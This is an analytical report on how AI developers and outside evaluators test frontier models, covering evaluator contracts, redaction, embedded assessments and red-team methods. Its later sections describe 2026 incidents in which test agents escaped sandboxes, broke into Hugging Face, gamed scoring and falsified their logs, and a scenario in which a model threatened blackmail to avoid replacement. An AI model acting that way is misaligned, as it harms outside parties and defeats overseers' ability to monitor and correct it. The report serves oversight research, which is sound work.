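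The scoring rule can matter even more. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol under an agreement that required OpenAI to approve its post, and found that the result depended heavily on how it scored cheating. If METR counted cheating as failure, Sol could complete tasks that take a person about 11.3 hours, according to the technology news site eWeek (2026). If it counted cheating as success, the figure rose to more than 270 hours, beyond the range where METR trusts the test. If a developer had used one rule and an outsider the other, their results would have differed by a factor of about 24, even though the model had behaved the same way.

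The available pairs are not a fair sample either, because developers usually decide who gets early access. Ticong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports, 12 of which METR produced in partnership with the developers. The other three concern Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen. If developers tend to refuse the testers they fear most, published pairs will understate how much developers' and outsiders' results differ.

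AISI's result on Astra holds up best against these objections. The gap between 0% and 12% is too large to be chance, and neither longer testing nor a different way of counting seems likely to explain it. AISI and OpenAI may have tested different versions, but OpenAI doesn't mention a difference. The main doubt is whether Astra attacked the simulated outsiders only because it could tell they weren't real. OpenAI's test has a similar weakness, since Astra often reasoned about whether the puzzles were meant to be impossible.

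The Gray Swan result on Astra is partly convincing, because a gap remains after allowing for the number of attempts, but the two sets of attacks were different. The exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic is good evidence that outsiders notice different faults, but not that developers' own tests are easier. AISI's success against GPT-5 could be due entirely to its better access, and the difference between Pattern Labs and OpenAI is small enough that the choice of challenges could explain it.

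Even the Astra result doesn't show that OpenAI chose an easier test because of who would read the card. OpenAI and AISI could learn more if each ran both tests on the same version of the model. If both got 0% on OpenAI's test and 12% on AISI's, the choice of test would explain the gap. Researchers would then need to know which other tests OpenAI considered and why it rejected them.

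## Who can edit or withhold an outside evaluator's findings?

OpenAI included AISI's results in GPT-6 Astra's system card but left them out of the summary at the front. Whoever controls the text therefore partly determines what readers learn from an outside test. OpenAI has published more of its terms for outside evaluators than most developers. Those terms let OpenAI read a report before publication and ask for changes. OpenAI also decides whether the evaluator gets access to its models again.

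### How a true sentence can soften a finding

A writer can play down a fault without writing anything false, such as by giving it a mild severity label. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, for example, classed the model's failures on sexual content as low in severity. The label may be right, but readers who can't see the model's answers have to trust it.

"No evidence" of a danger can mean that testers looked hard and found nothing, or that they barely looked. In the same card, OpenAI wrote that it lacked "definitive evidence" that GPT-5 could give a novice meaningful help in causing severe biological harm, but it treated the model as highly capable in biology as a precaution. A reader who saw only the sentence about evidence could have mistaken OpenAI's uncertainty for reassurance.

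The sentence also contains a threshold. OpenAI's is meaningful help to a novice, so a model that helped only trained biologists could fall below it. METR's time estimate for GPT-5 also depends on a threshold, a 50% success rate. If METR had required 80%, the estimate would have been shorter and the model would have looked less capable.

Averages can hide the worst case, and so can China's single pass mark. OpenAI's statement that Astra broke fewer restrictions than Sol overall left out the attacks on outsiders that AISI found.

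A developer can also leave a test out. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI says of outside evaluators, "Where possible and relevant, we report on their findings in our systems cards". OpenAI decides what is relevant, and readers of the card cannot tell what it judged irrelevant.

All of these choices have honest uses. Engineers need severity labels to decide what to repair first, and nobody can read 28,000 test results. Researchers would need to compare the evaluator's draft with the published text to show that a developer had softened a finding, but developers have little reason to release the drafts.

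### What evaluators agree to

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reproduces parts of its contracts with the organisations that test its models before release. Under one clause, an evaluator could publish non-commercial research only after submitting it to OpenAI "for review and approval in writing". OpenAI says it reviews these publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the clause as published does not limit the review to those grounds, so on paper OpenAI had a veto. The published material shows no sign that OpenAI used the veto to block an unwelcome finding, and several evaluators published their own reports on its models, including METR on GPT-5 and Apollo on o1.

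The contracts also defined confidential information broadly, to include the evaluator's own work for OpenAI, the terms of the contract, and anything produced with a model that was still unreleased when the evaluator wanted to publish. If an evaluator found a fault so serious that OpenAI cancelled the release, the evaluator would still need OpenAI's permission to describe it. A rule like this would tend to keep the most consequential findings out of the public record, even if OpenAI wrote it only to protect its products. Another, less restrictive excerpt let most confidentiality duties expire after two years and exempted research on versions that anyone could use.

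OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or in free use of its models, and says no payment depends on the results. Some assessors decline, which removes one source of pressure, but they still need the developer's permission to test the next model. Anthropic did not let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, which shows that early access can stop, although nothing suggests that Anthropic was punishing AISI for an earlier result.

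The principles for outside assessments that OpenAI published in September 2026 include time to fix faults before publication, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Computer security has a similar custom, because publishing an attack before anyone has fixed the fault would help criminals. A delay can also soften a report, since a fault the developer has already fixed sounds less alarming than one that remains.

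Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* is meant to limit such delays to the faults that need them. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, gives developers advance notice of security vulnerabilities that criminals could soon exploit and that have a feasible technical fix. It puts most behavioural problems in a separate category. A chatbot's habit of flattering users, for example, gives criminals little to exploit, so there is less reason to delay disclosing it.

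### A redaction statement in METR's risk report

An evaluator that has to remove information can at least tell readers whether the removal matters. METR does this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May. The report covers a pilot exercise in which METR assessed the danger that AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would pose if they pursued goals their developers did not intend. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to the unedited reasoning those models write before answering.

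METR states at the start of the report that, except where the text notes otherwise, "there was no additional redacted information that was important to our conclusions". Readers still can't see what the companies removed, so they have to trust METR's judgment of what was important. But the statement makes it harder to hide a removal that changes the result. If a company insisted on cutting the main evidence for an alarming conclusion, METR would have to disclose the cut, drop the statement or write something false.

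### OpenAI's embedded evaluators

On September 12, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. Embedded evaluators work inside a developer, so they can examine how it trains and uses its models instead of testing only the finished product. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident because the problem arose much earlier in development.

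OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 16, names four evaluators with different tasks and readers: Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, and will set its own priorities within the access it gets. Goodfire will study what happens inside a model as it trains. According to the announcement, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Goodfire's main readers are OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the findings to make models safer.

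Goodfire's assignment is therefore close to engineering red teaming, while Apollo and Transluce write mainly for the public. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and was turned down. If Goodfire's published findings turn out milder than Apollo's, the intended reader would be only one of several possible reasons.

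Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an agreement under which Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the removals affected its conclusions. The paper calls such rights "meta-transparency" rights and treats them as essential to the agreement.

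Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a planned six-week review of the tests OpenAI uses to detect problems such as deception and manipulation. The Transluce staff doing the review take no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and must approve each of them. Transluce has editorial control, but OpenAI sees the report first and can ask it to remove intellectual property "and other non-public information". Transluce cannot publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally. The full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

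These terms give OpenAI considerable control over the evidence, though not a general veto over what Apollo and Transluce conclude. Nearly everything an embedded evaluator sees is non-public, so the grounds for redaction in Transluce's agreement could cover most of what makes the assessment worthwhile. A dispute over redaction goes first to Transluce's contact at OpenAI and then to OpenAI's executives and the board committee. Transluce describes the committee as independent, but it is still part of OpenAI's governance. If OpenAI removes important evidence, the public will learn that something is missing but may not learn whether it was alarming.

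The rule about internal models is a clearer case of withholding. Apollo warns that some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. Transluce will examine at least one such model and OpenAI's board committee will read the findings, but customers and regulators who rely on the public report will not see them.

Transluce also plans a fuller assessment in early 2027, but the details aren't settled, so it will be writing its first report while it needs OpenAI's agreement on the second. To make pressure easier to spot, it has promised to publish what access it requested and which requests OpenAI refused.

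### The dispute over Apollo's scope

A developer can also limit a report by limiting what the evaluator sees. Apollo had planned to check four claims: that OpenAI's training did not encourage models to subvert their developers, that strong tests did not provoke subversion, that models had not attempted it during internal use, and that any reasoning behind subversion would be detectable. In early December, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as "one part of one model's training".

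*OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". Chen also said the company was disappointed at an attempt to influence its decision during talks. The word "initial" leaves room for OpenAI to widen the access later. But researchers at Nightingale, an AI safety group, said the access offered was less than OpenAI had announced and too little to assess the four claims.

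Apollo's access was so narrow that it saw no internal use, so it could truthfully write that it had found no evidence of subversion during internal use. Its right to explain the limits on its access should keep that sentence from misleading careful readers. The dispute suggests that this right has some value, since the confidentiality terms OpenAI published in 2025 might have barred an evaluator from discussing its agreement at all. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo accepted the pilot despite saying that its terms fell short of a credible embedded evaluation. An evaluator that wants any access may have little power to insist on better terms.

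### What employees can tell an evaluator

Evaluators also learn from talking with employees. Sydney Von Arx, Nightingale's founder, told NPR for *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees "help you find your blind spots". Employees may know about a fault that no outsider would have thought to test for, so restricting interviews could lead to fewer surprising findings as well as softer wording.

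Von Arx said that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to OpenAI employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo can speak freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches Apollo's staff, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, so an employee who wanted to report a problem quietly would be unlikely to go to Apollo. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to talk to other employees, that the field has not yet agreed on standards for embedded evaluation, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

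Apollo also can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule protects OpenAI from rumours and mistakes. It also lets OpenAI decline to confirm something true and embarrassing, although Apollo can then tell readers that OpenAI declined.

Six weeks before the agreements, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. All three had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). On October 8, they published an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees, in which they denied mishandling sensitive information and wrote that the company's messages about the dismissals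 had made former colleagues "afraid to speak" (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct*, 2026).

OpenAI answered the next day that the three had committed a "significant breach of trust", that it had investigated before dismissing them, and that the decision had nothing to do with their raising safety concerns. The researchers accused the company of putting corporate interests ahead of safety, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

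Outsiders can't easily tell which account is right, because that depends on what the researchers shared, with whom, and whether they had permission. If OpenAI is right, it enforced a rule that most employers have. Even so, other employees may decide that talking to outsiders is risky and be more guarded with an evaluator who arrives the following month. This would be hard to detect because there is no record of conversations that didn't happen.

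### The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations that includes METR and Transluce, has tried to set common minimum conditions for independent evaluations in a standard called AEF-1. For example, the developer must not control the evaluator's organisation or finances, and the evaluator must disclose relevant conflicts of interest and publish a policy for reporting vulnerabilities. Evaluators complete a checklist so that readers can see which conditions applied. METR used the standard for its Frontier Risk Report, and Transluce plans to use it at OpenAI.

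On September 18, six days after Altman's promise, the Forum published an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than 100 people signed it, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Some signatories run or work for evaluation organisations, which would gain work and influence if developers agreed to the letter's demands. The table compares the main demands with Transluce's published terms.

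| Subject | The letter's condition | Transluce's terms at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | None that depends on the findings | None, but OpenAI covers computing costs |
| Access | Equal to that of highly privileged employees | A handful of models and selected tests; not "employee-like" |
| Editing | Full editorial control for the evaluator | Editorial control, with two restrictions |
| Redaction | Time-limited, to protect intellectual property, customers, privacy, security or public safety | Intellectual property and other non-public information; no results on internal-only models |
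| Board | Prompt and unfiltered contact | Full report to the board's safety committee, with direct contact allowed |
| Retaliation | Protection from lawsuits and loss of funding | None among the terms Transluce lists |

The terms are closest to the letter's conditions on payment and contact with the board. They differ most on access and redaction, which most affect what the public can learn. Under the letter's conditions, OpenAI could still remove the design of its monitoring software if criminals might exploit it, but it could not remove a test result merely because it had never published that result.

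Even full access and editorial control would not ensure that a developer acted on an evaluator's findings. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding evaluators "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on the developer's decisions.

### Are the evaluators independent?

Joe Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) is the most detailed criticism of the Forum. It traces connections between AI companies, charities and the Forum's members. Wealthy people invest in AI companies and also fund the charities that support many of the evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Bak-Coleman asks whether anyone would trust an oil-safety group with similar links to BP and Shell.

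The comparison is a fair test of public trust, but it doesn't show how funding influences the findings. An investor might want reassuring reports that protect a company's value. But many of the charities are worried about AI catastrophe, and their support could encourage alarming reports. It could also steer evaluators towards catastrophic risks and away from everyday ones such as bias. Bak-Coleman's map of connections can't distinguish between these effects, and it doesn't compare findings by evaluators with different funders.

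*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) points out that the AEF-1 checklist asks whether evaluation staff work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation, but not about job offers, recent jobs or past consulting. One member of the team that assessed Anthropic in November was discussing a job with the company, yet the answer on the checklist was "No". Another person, who worked on METR's Frontier Risk Report, had previously worked at OpenAI, one of the companies the report covered, and the checklist did not mention this. Scientific journals often have stricter rules. *PNAS*, for instance, counts competing interests from the previous 48 months.

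Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosure for the job talks, so readers could learn about them despite the checklist. AEF-1's general duty to disclose relevant conflicts might also cover a pending job offer, but the evaluator decides what is relevant. A direct question would require an answer. Bak-Coleman quotes with approval the stricter test in METR's conflict policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider would have materially less trust in the assessment after reading the full details.

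AEF-1 also bars the developer under test from controlling the evaluator, but does not bar that developer's competitors from doing so. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would still allow the assessment. Bak-Coleman does not claim that Anthropic controls Goodfire.

The objection about future access is harder to answer. An evaluator that expects not to be invited back after a harsh report has a reason to soften it, and Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 cannot remove that pressure. Disclosure doesn't help much, because every evaluator that depends on voluntary access could disclose the same thing. The Forum's letter goes further than its standard by calling for funding that continues after an unflattering report, but funding alone can't get an evaluator back into a company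 that refuses access.

People involved in the Forum responded to Bak-Coleman's first article by pointing to AEF-1, which became the subject of the second article. OpenAI's announcement also lists conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods among its protocols, so OpenAI's agreements may be stricter about job offers than AEF-1 is.

### A government report that nobody published

Public bodies don't depend on developers for contracts, but they may have other reasons to withhold a report. In October 2024, NIST, the US standards institute, supported a two-day exercise at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, in which a few dozen researchers attacked a language model and several other AI systems. Will Knight's *Inside the US Government's Unpublished Report on AI Safety* (WIRED, August 2025) reports that they found 139 new ways to make the systems misbehave, such as by leaking personal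 data or producing misinformation.

The teams also found weaknesses in NIST's own guidance for testing AI, including risk categories that were too vague to use. NIST never published the report. People familiar with the matter told WIRED anonymously that the report was one of several AI documents the agency withheld for fear of clashing with the incoming Trump administration.

If their explanation is right, the officials were worried about a powerful reader who had not commissioned the test and might not have objected to its results. The test does not seem to have been lenient, since it produced many findings and reflected badly on the agency's own guidance. The officials' worry had its effect afterwards, when companies that could have used the report to improve their own tests could not read it.

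## Does red teaming for engineers find what other testing misses?

If compliance testing produces fewer surprises, tests done for engineers should produce more. No known study has counted surprises under both kinds of test, but some testers have described what they were free to look for. In 2026, AI models broke into outside systems during security tests, and the record of how each break-in was discovered shows who notices an unexpected fault.

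### What Microsoft's red team looks for

Microsoft's AI red team comes close to pure engineering red teaming because it only finds faults and leaves each product's developers to fix them. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes what the team learned from more than 80 operations up to October 2024.

The team starts by asking what harm a product could cause, then works back to how an attacker, or an ordinary user by accident, might bring it about. The answers depend on what the system can do and where people will use it. A model that summarises patients' records needs more attention than the same model helping someone write a story. A small model that can't read encoded text doesn't need a test for hidden instructions in that form. China's standard, by contrast, requires every company to check the same 31 risks.

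Microsoft's approach revealed faults that a fixed list of typed prompts would probably have missed. One model usually refused to help with illegal activities when the testers typed the request, but often complied when they wrote the instructions on an image. In another operation, the testers used prompts in a less common language to discover a system's internal functions. They then hid instructions that made the system write a script using those functions, and ran the script to extract users' private data. A test that scored each prompt separately could easily have missed the first step.

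At least one useful finding was unsurprising. A video-processing product contained an outdated component with a well-known type of weakness, which could have let an attacker reach the company's internal resources. An automated scan for old software might have found the same fault. The product's developers updated the component and isolated it from the network. This is the only one of the five case studies in which Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a repair.

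Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that benchmarks can only measure harms that somebody has already defined, while a red team can discover new ones. Other teams at Microsoft run the benchmarks and can build new ones from what the red team finds, so a harm discovered one year can be in a benchmark the next. If that happens often, a compliance test will tend to lag behind engineering tests even if nobody is trying to make it easy.

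There is still little evidence that Microsoft's red team finds more than a compliance test would. The company chose which cases to describe, and it does not say how many faults the team found, how many the developers fixed, or whether any finding delayed a product. The team also uses some lists of its own, because it works with Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI to define categories of harmful content that match a company standard.

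### When a company restrains its own testers

For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China who red team generative AI or do closely related work. Some worked for technology companies or firms that sell red teaming, and others for universities or government projects.

Several accounts support the suspicion about compliance testing. One tester, on a team of four, checked a social media company's comment-writing bot for banned keywords. Each member had their own set of words, and the team discussed nothing else. An outside expert testing a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat them. Neither tester was likely to report a fault that didn't involve the assigned terms.

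An engineer at an online shopping company explained more frankly that regulators would probably punish only the worst offender, so the company aimed to be the "second least" compliant. In terms of the persuasion model, the standard was the least careful competitor's behaviour, so it could be very low.

Testers who worked for the people building a product had problems too. One team attacked weather-prediction software and managed to pause the sensors that fed it data. Managers at first liked the fake disaster reports that the team made the system produce and considered using them to promote the product, but they later ordered the team to stop. "They want the blue team to win," one tester explained, referring to the staff, often a system's developers, who defend it against the red team. The defenders could not fix the flaw because it lay in the basic design. On another project, a tester's boss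 hinted on the fifth day that letting the blue team win would avoid trouble later.

Neither tester blamed a regulator or a customer. In the earlier calculation with invented costs, engineers wanted to know about every fault because repairs were cheap. A flaw in the basic design may cost far more to repair, particularly just before a launch, and the managers who would have to delay the product may not expect to bear the loss. They would then have much the same reason to avoid bad news as a company that fears a regulator. Eleven interviewees described red teaming that began only after the software had been built, and four said it started just before release.

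Working closely with developers can also narrow the range of attacks a tester thinks to try. One researcher said that testers who know how a model was trained tend to look for faults along the same lines and fall into the developers' "defense trap". Familiarity seemed to have a similar effect on the supply-chain auditors. Another tester's manager told the team to skip attacks already described online, because the engineers would have fixed those. That instruction encourages new ideas, but the team will miss any old faults the engineers haven't fixed.

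These are individual recollections, and Ren and colleagues did not ask the managers for their accounts or count the faults each team found. More than half of the testers had less than a year's experience. In the weather case, the team made its surprising finding before the order to stop came, so the case is better evidence of how managers react to unwelcome findings than of whether engineers' red teams make them.

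### What prompting leaves out

In *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues drew on 26 interviews and their observations of three public red-teaming events. They found that most red teaming of generative AI consists of prompting, in which people or software give a system inputs and look for bad outputs. Military and computer-security red teams often examine the organisation around a system as well. CISA's team, for instance, found that an infrastructure company's staff did not notice an attack in progress.

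Prompting can't reveal that nobody reads the security alerts or that an employee may be afraid to stop a test. However hard its prompts are, an engineering team that only writes prompts will miss such faults, just as a compliance team will.

The public events were also limited because visitors could test only systems that a developer had already built, so they had no say in earlier decisions. Visitors may notice harms that employees overlook, but by then the developer has more to lose from changing its plans. Singh and colleagues want the public to take part earlier, although their study does not test whether this would uncover more faults.

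### How the break-ins of 2026 came to light

In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that models had attacked real outside systems or people during tests of hacking ability. The tests all omitted some of the safeguards used on public products so that the results would show what the models could do.

| Incident | What exposed it | Earlier warning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face, July 2026 | Hugging Face's investigation and an OpenAI security alert | OpenAI staff had seen agents break out of their test environment |
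| Claude models enter three organisations' systems | Anthropic's review of old test records | Anthropic's system cards had described similar behaviour |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 enters another system, January 2026 | Anthropic's preparation of records for METR | Anthropic's first review had missed it |
| Claude Mythos 5 attacks a software project, reported in August 2026 | AISI's own test | Anthropic's system cards had described similar behaviour |

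#### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn a software weakness into a working attack. The models ran as agents, meaning programs that plan and act on their own, and they were supposed to be cut off from each other and from the internet. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes several early warnings:

- In May, agents in training began leaving notes for each other in a shared store of software packages. Some got onto the internet, and an internal team saw part of this activity.
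- On June 27, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the store as a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.
- On July 4, heavy use by the agents made the store crash. Staff found that agents had taken control of it, shut it down, closed the routes they knew of and restarted the tests on July 7.

Agents found another way out the next day, and between July 11 and 13 they broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that someone had attacked it. OpenAI got in touch the following day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19, a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's systems set off an alert. While investigating it, OpenAI found stolen Hugging Face credentials, and on July 20 the two companies worked out that they were probably looking at the same incident.

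About a week after the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI learned that its own models were responsible (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The benchmark was an engineering test meant to help OpenAI design safeguards, but it measured only how well agents solved their tasks. The biggest surprise of the exercise came to light through monitoring and Hugging Face.

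An engineering test can find a fault and still fail if the finding does not reach someone who will act on it. By June 27, some employees already knew that agents were communicating and getting around restrictions, but the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not yet understand how important this was. OpenAI accepts that some of the early signals could have led to a faster response.

OpenAI then invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 agents exchanging over 70,000 messages and files, with about 700 of the agents joining the attack. The investigators found that the agents could already produce the benchmark's answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scoring worked, so that they could pass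 off cheating as honest work. News reports had generally assumed that the agents were trying to steal the answers.

Some agents had also learned to falsify the record of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained false entries, all on a small scale. Engineers depend on these records in any later review to see what happened.

OpenAI set the limits of the outside investigation, which covered June 26 to July 13 and left out the warnings in May, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems and the company's response. When the investigators told OpenAI that their data were incomplete, the company invited them back twice and gave them more data. Showing the developer a draft first can therefore improve a report as well as soften it.

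METR took no fee for its analysis, apart from free access to OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. But it wrote that it had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this worry affected some of its judgments during drafting, editing and redaction. METR stands by its main conclusions. Still, evaluators have rarely said this plainly that the need for future cooperation influenced a report, and METR's admission supports the claim about safer wording.

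#### Anthropic and AISI

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to begin checking its own test records two days later, on July 23, according to Alspach (2026) in *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*. TechSpot's *Anthropic admits Claude isn't "perfectly aligned" after AI models went rogue* reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents across six of them. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in an outside partner's setup had connected them. One model published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded.

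The first review missed a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found it in August, while gathering records to share with METR. The incident had happened in January, so the evidence had been in the records for about seven months. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

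Preparing the records for METR helped Anthropic make this finding, because it exposed a gap in Anthropic's first search before METR had read anything. Another company's public disclosure had prompted that first search. Both facts count against a simple version of the suspicion, that outside readers only make developers look less carefully.

The incidents were also very rare, occurring in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. If every run carried the same risk, a test of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4% chance of including at least one. A small test would probably have missed the problem whether it was for a regulator or for engineers. Large developers can search far more records than most outsiders, but someone has to decide that the search is worth doing.

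AISI found its incident in its own test, in which it had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. The model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 more aggressive than the other models they tested, but they disagreed about why newer models behaved better. The improvement might come from better training, or the newer models might have recognised that they were being tested, in which case engineers would only appear to have fixed something.

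Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to two model habits that the company's earlier system cards had already described. One was motivated reasoning, in which a model talks itself into the conclusion that suits its task, and the other was a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow goal. Readers of those cards could have known that Claude was sometimes reckless, but not that some of the test environments were connected to the internet, which engineers most needed to know.

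### Could testing the finished model have caught it?

Outside evaluators have often seen a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research considers this too late to have caught the Hugging Face incident. Apollo also points out that internal use carries dangers, that many risks depend on the developer's procedures as much as on the model, and that a model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested.

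The incident supports the points about internal use and procedures well. The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so there would have been no final version to test. The decision on June 27 to let the run continue was a failure of procedure, which nobody could have found by prompting the model.

A test of a finished model could still have given a useful warning. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did release, also took part in the attack, and METR's separate test of Sol found so much cheating that the result depended mostly on how METR scored the cheating. Such a test can show that a model tends to cheat on hard tasks, though not that hundreds of copies will cooperate to do it.

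Apollo Research has a stake in the argument, since it now has a team working inside OpenAI. Access alone would not have been enough, because OpenAI's own staff had plenty of it and underestimated what they saw. Apollo accepts that developers know much more about their own training runs than outsiders can feasibly learn, but argues that outsiders can bring specialised skill in detecting deceptive models and can confirm a developer's claims without revealing its secrets.

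### Embarrassing results that developers published

Developers sometimes publish surprising findings they could have withheld. A well-known example is in Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4. In a fictional office scenario, the model read emails saying that another AI would replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of runs, even when the emails said that the replacement shared its values. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the model few other options. Anthropic also reported in the card that Apollo had advised against releasing an early version of the model.

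The reports on the 2026 incidents contain similar admissions. OpenAI reported that its staff had let the June run continue, and Anthropic described an incident that its first review had missed. These examples count against the idea that a public report will contain only safe, expected findings. A developer can run one demanding test for its engineers and publish much of what it learns.

Still, nobody outside a company can say what share of its embarrassing results it publishes. Publishing them can also serve a developer's interests, by building trust or suggesting that its models are unusually powerful. OpenAI could hardly have stayed silent about the Hugging Face case for long, because Hugging Face was investigating too. Forlini notes that OpenAI's report left out the instructions it had given the agents and contained no code, while Hugging Face's earlier account included code and evidence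 from its systems.

The theory of disclosure may explain part of Anthropic's behaviour. After OpenAI's announcement, people were likely to ask other developers whether the same thing had happened to them, and silence would have looked suspicious. But Anthropic may also have started looking because it had just learned that such an incident was possible.

### Do companies repair what outsiders find?

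A surprising finding helps engineers only if they act on it. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 study from Harvard's Belfer Center, examined 449 reports on leading AI models by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations. Its researchers identified 179 findings that met their definition of a significant risk. For 154 of these (86%), they found no specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model or a new safeguard, that the model's developer had publicly linked to the finding.

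Companies may have repaired more than 14% of the faults, because a developer can repair a fault without announcing it, or announce the repair without saying who found the fault. If developers publicly credited an outsider for only one repair in four, they repaired about 56% of the faults. If they gave credit for nearly every repair, the share is close to 14%. The public record can't show which estimate is closer.

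The study also has no comparison group. To learn whether engineers respond better to findings from their own red team, researchers would need the same figures for internal reports, which developers rarely publish. OpenAI took one day to fix the faults that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, which shows that an outside finding can get quick attention, at least when the tester reports directly to the people who can fix it.

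Governments seem to have responded weakly as well. The researchers could trace some effect on policy for 40 of the 211 findings they classed as adverse, and only one of those involved a binding action. For most of the 211, a developer that did nothing would have faced no visible penalty from a regulator.

### David Robinson's criticism of repair after the fact

David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, left the company and criticised it in an essay in The Atlantic on October 3, 2026. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), Robinson argued that OpenAI moves too quickly from one launch to the next, and that dealing with problems as they appear will fail once AI agents act on their own. Robinson said developers should copy nuclear power plants and busy airports, where several layers of protection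 keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. Robinson's objection applies to engineering red teaming as much as to compliance work.

The events of July give some support to Robinson's argument. After the store crashed, OpenAI's engineers fixed specific weaknesses but not the agents' tendency to look for others, and the agents found a new route within a day of the restart. A developer can correct a chatbot's bad test answer before any customer sees it, but an agent that breaks into another company during a test does harm before anyone writes the report.

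Bullwinkel and colleagues defend repeated rounds of attack and repair, which Microsoft used on its Phi-3 models. They accept that no system will be completely safe and aim to make attacks steadily more expensive. That goal is reasonable for a product facing outside attackers, who may give up if an attack costs more than it is worth. It is less reassuring for agents that kept working on tasks they believed to be impossible and had, in OpenAI's words, "a range of reasoning tokens", in some cases far more than its customers can use.

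Systems with layers of protection still need red teaming, because someone has to check that each layer works and that one mistake can't disable them all. But the layers change what testers should look for. A team checking OpenAI's test environment might have asked how long agents could misbehave before anyone noticed, and whether the person on call had clear instructions to stop them. A regulator's checklist could include those questions as easily as an engineer's plan could.

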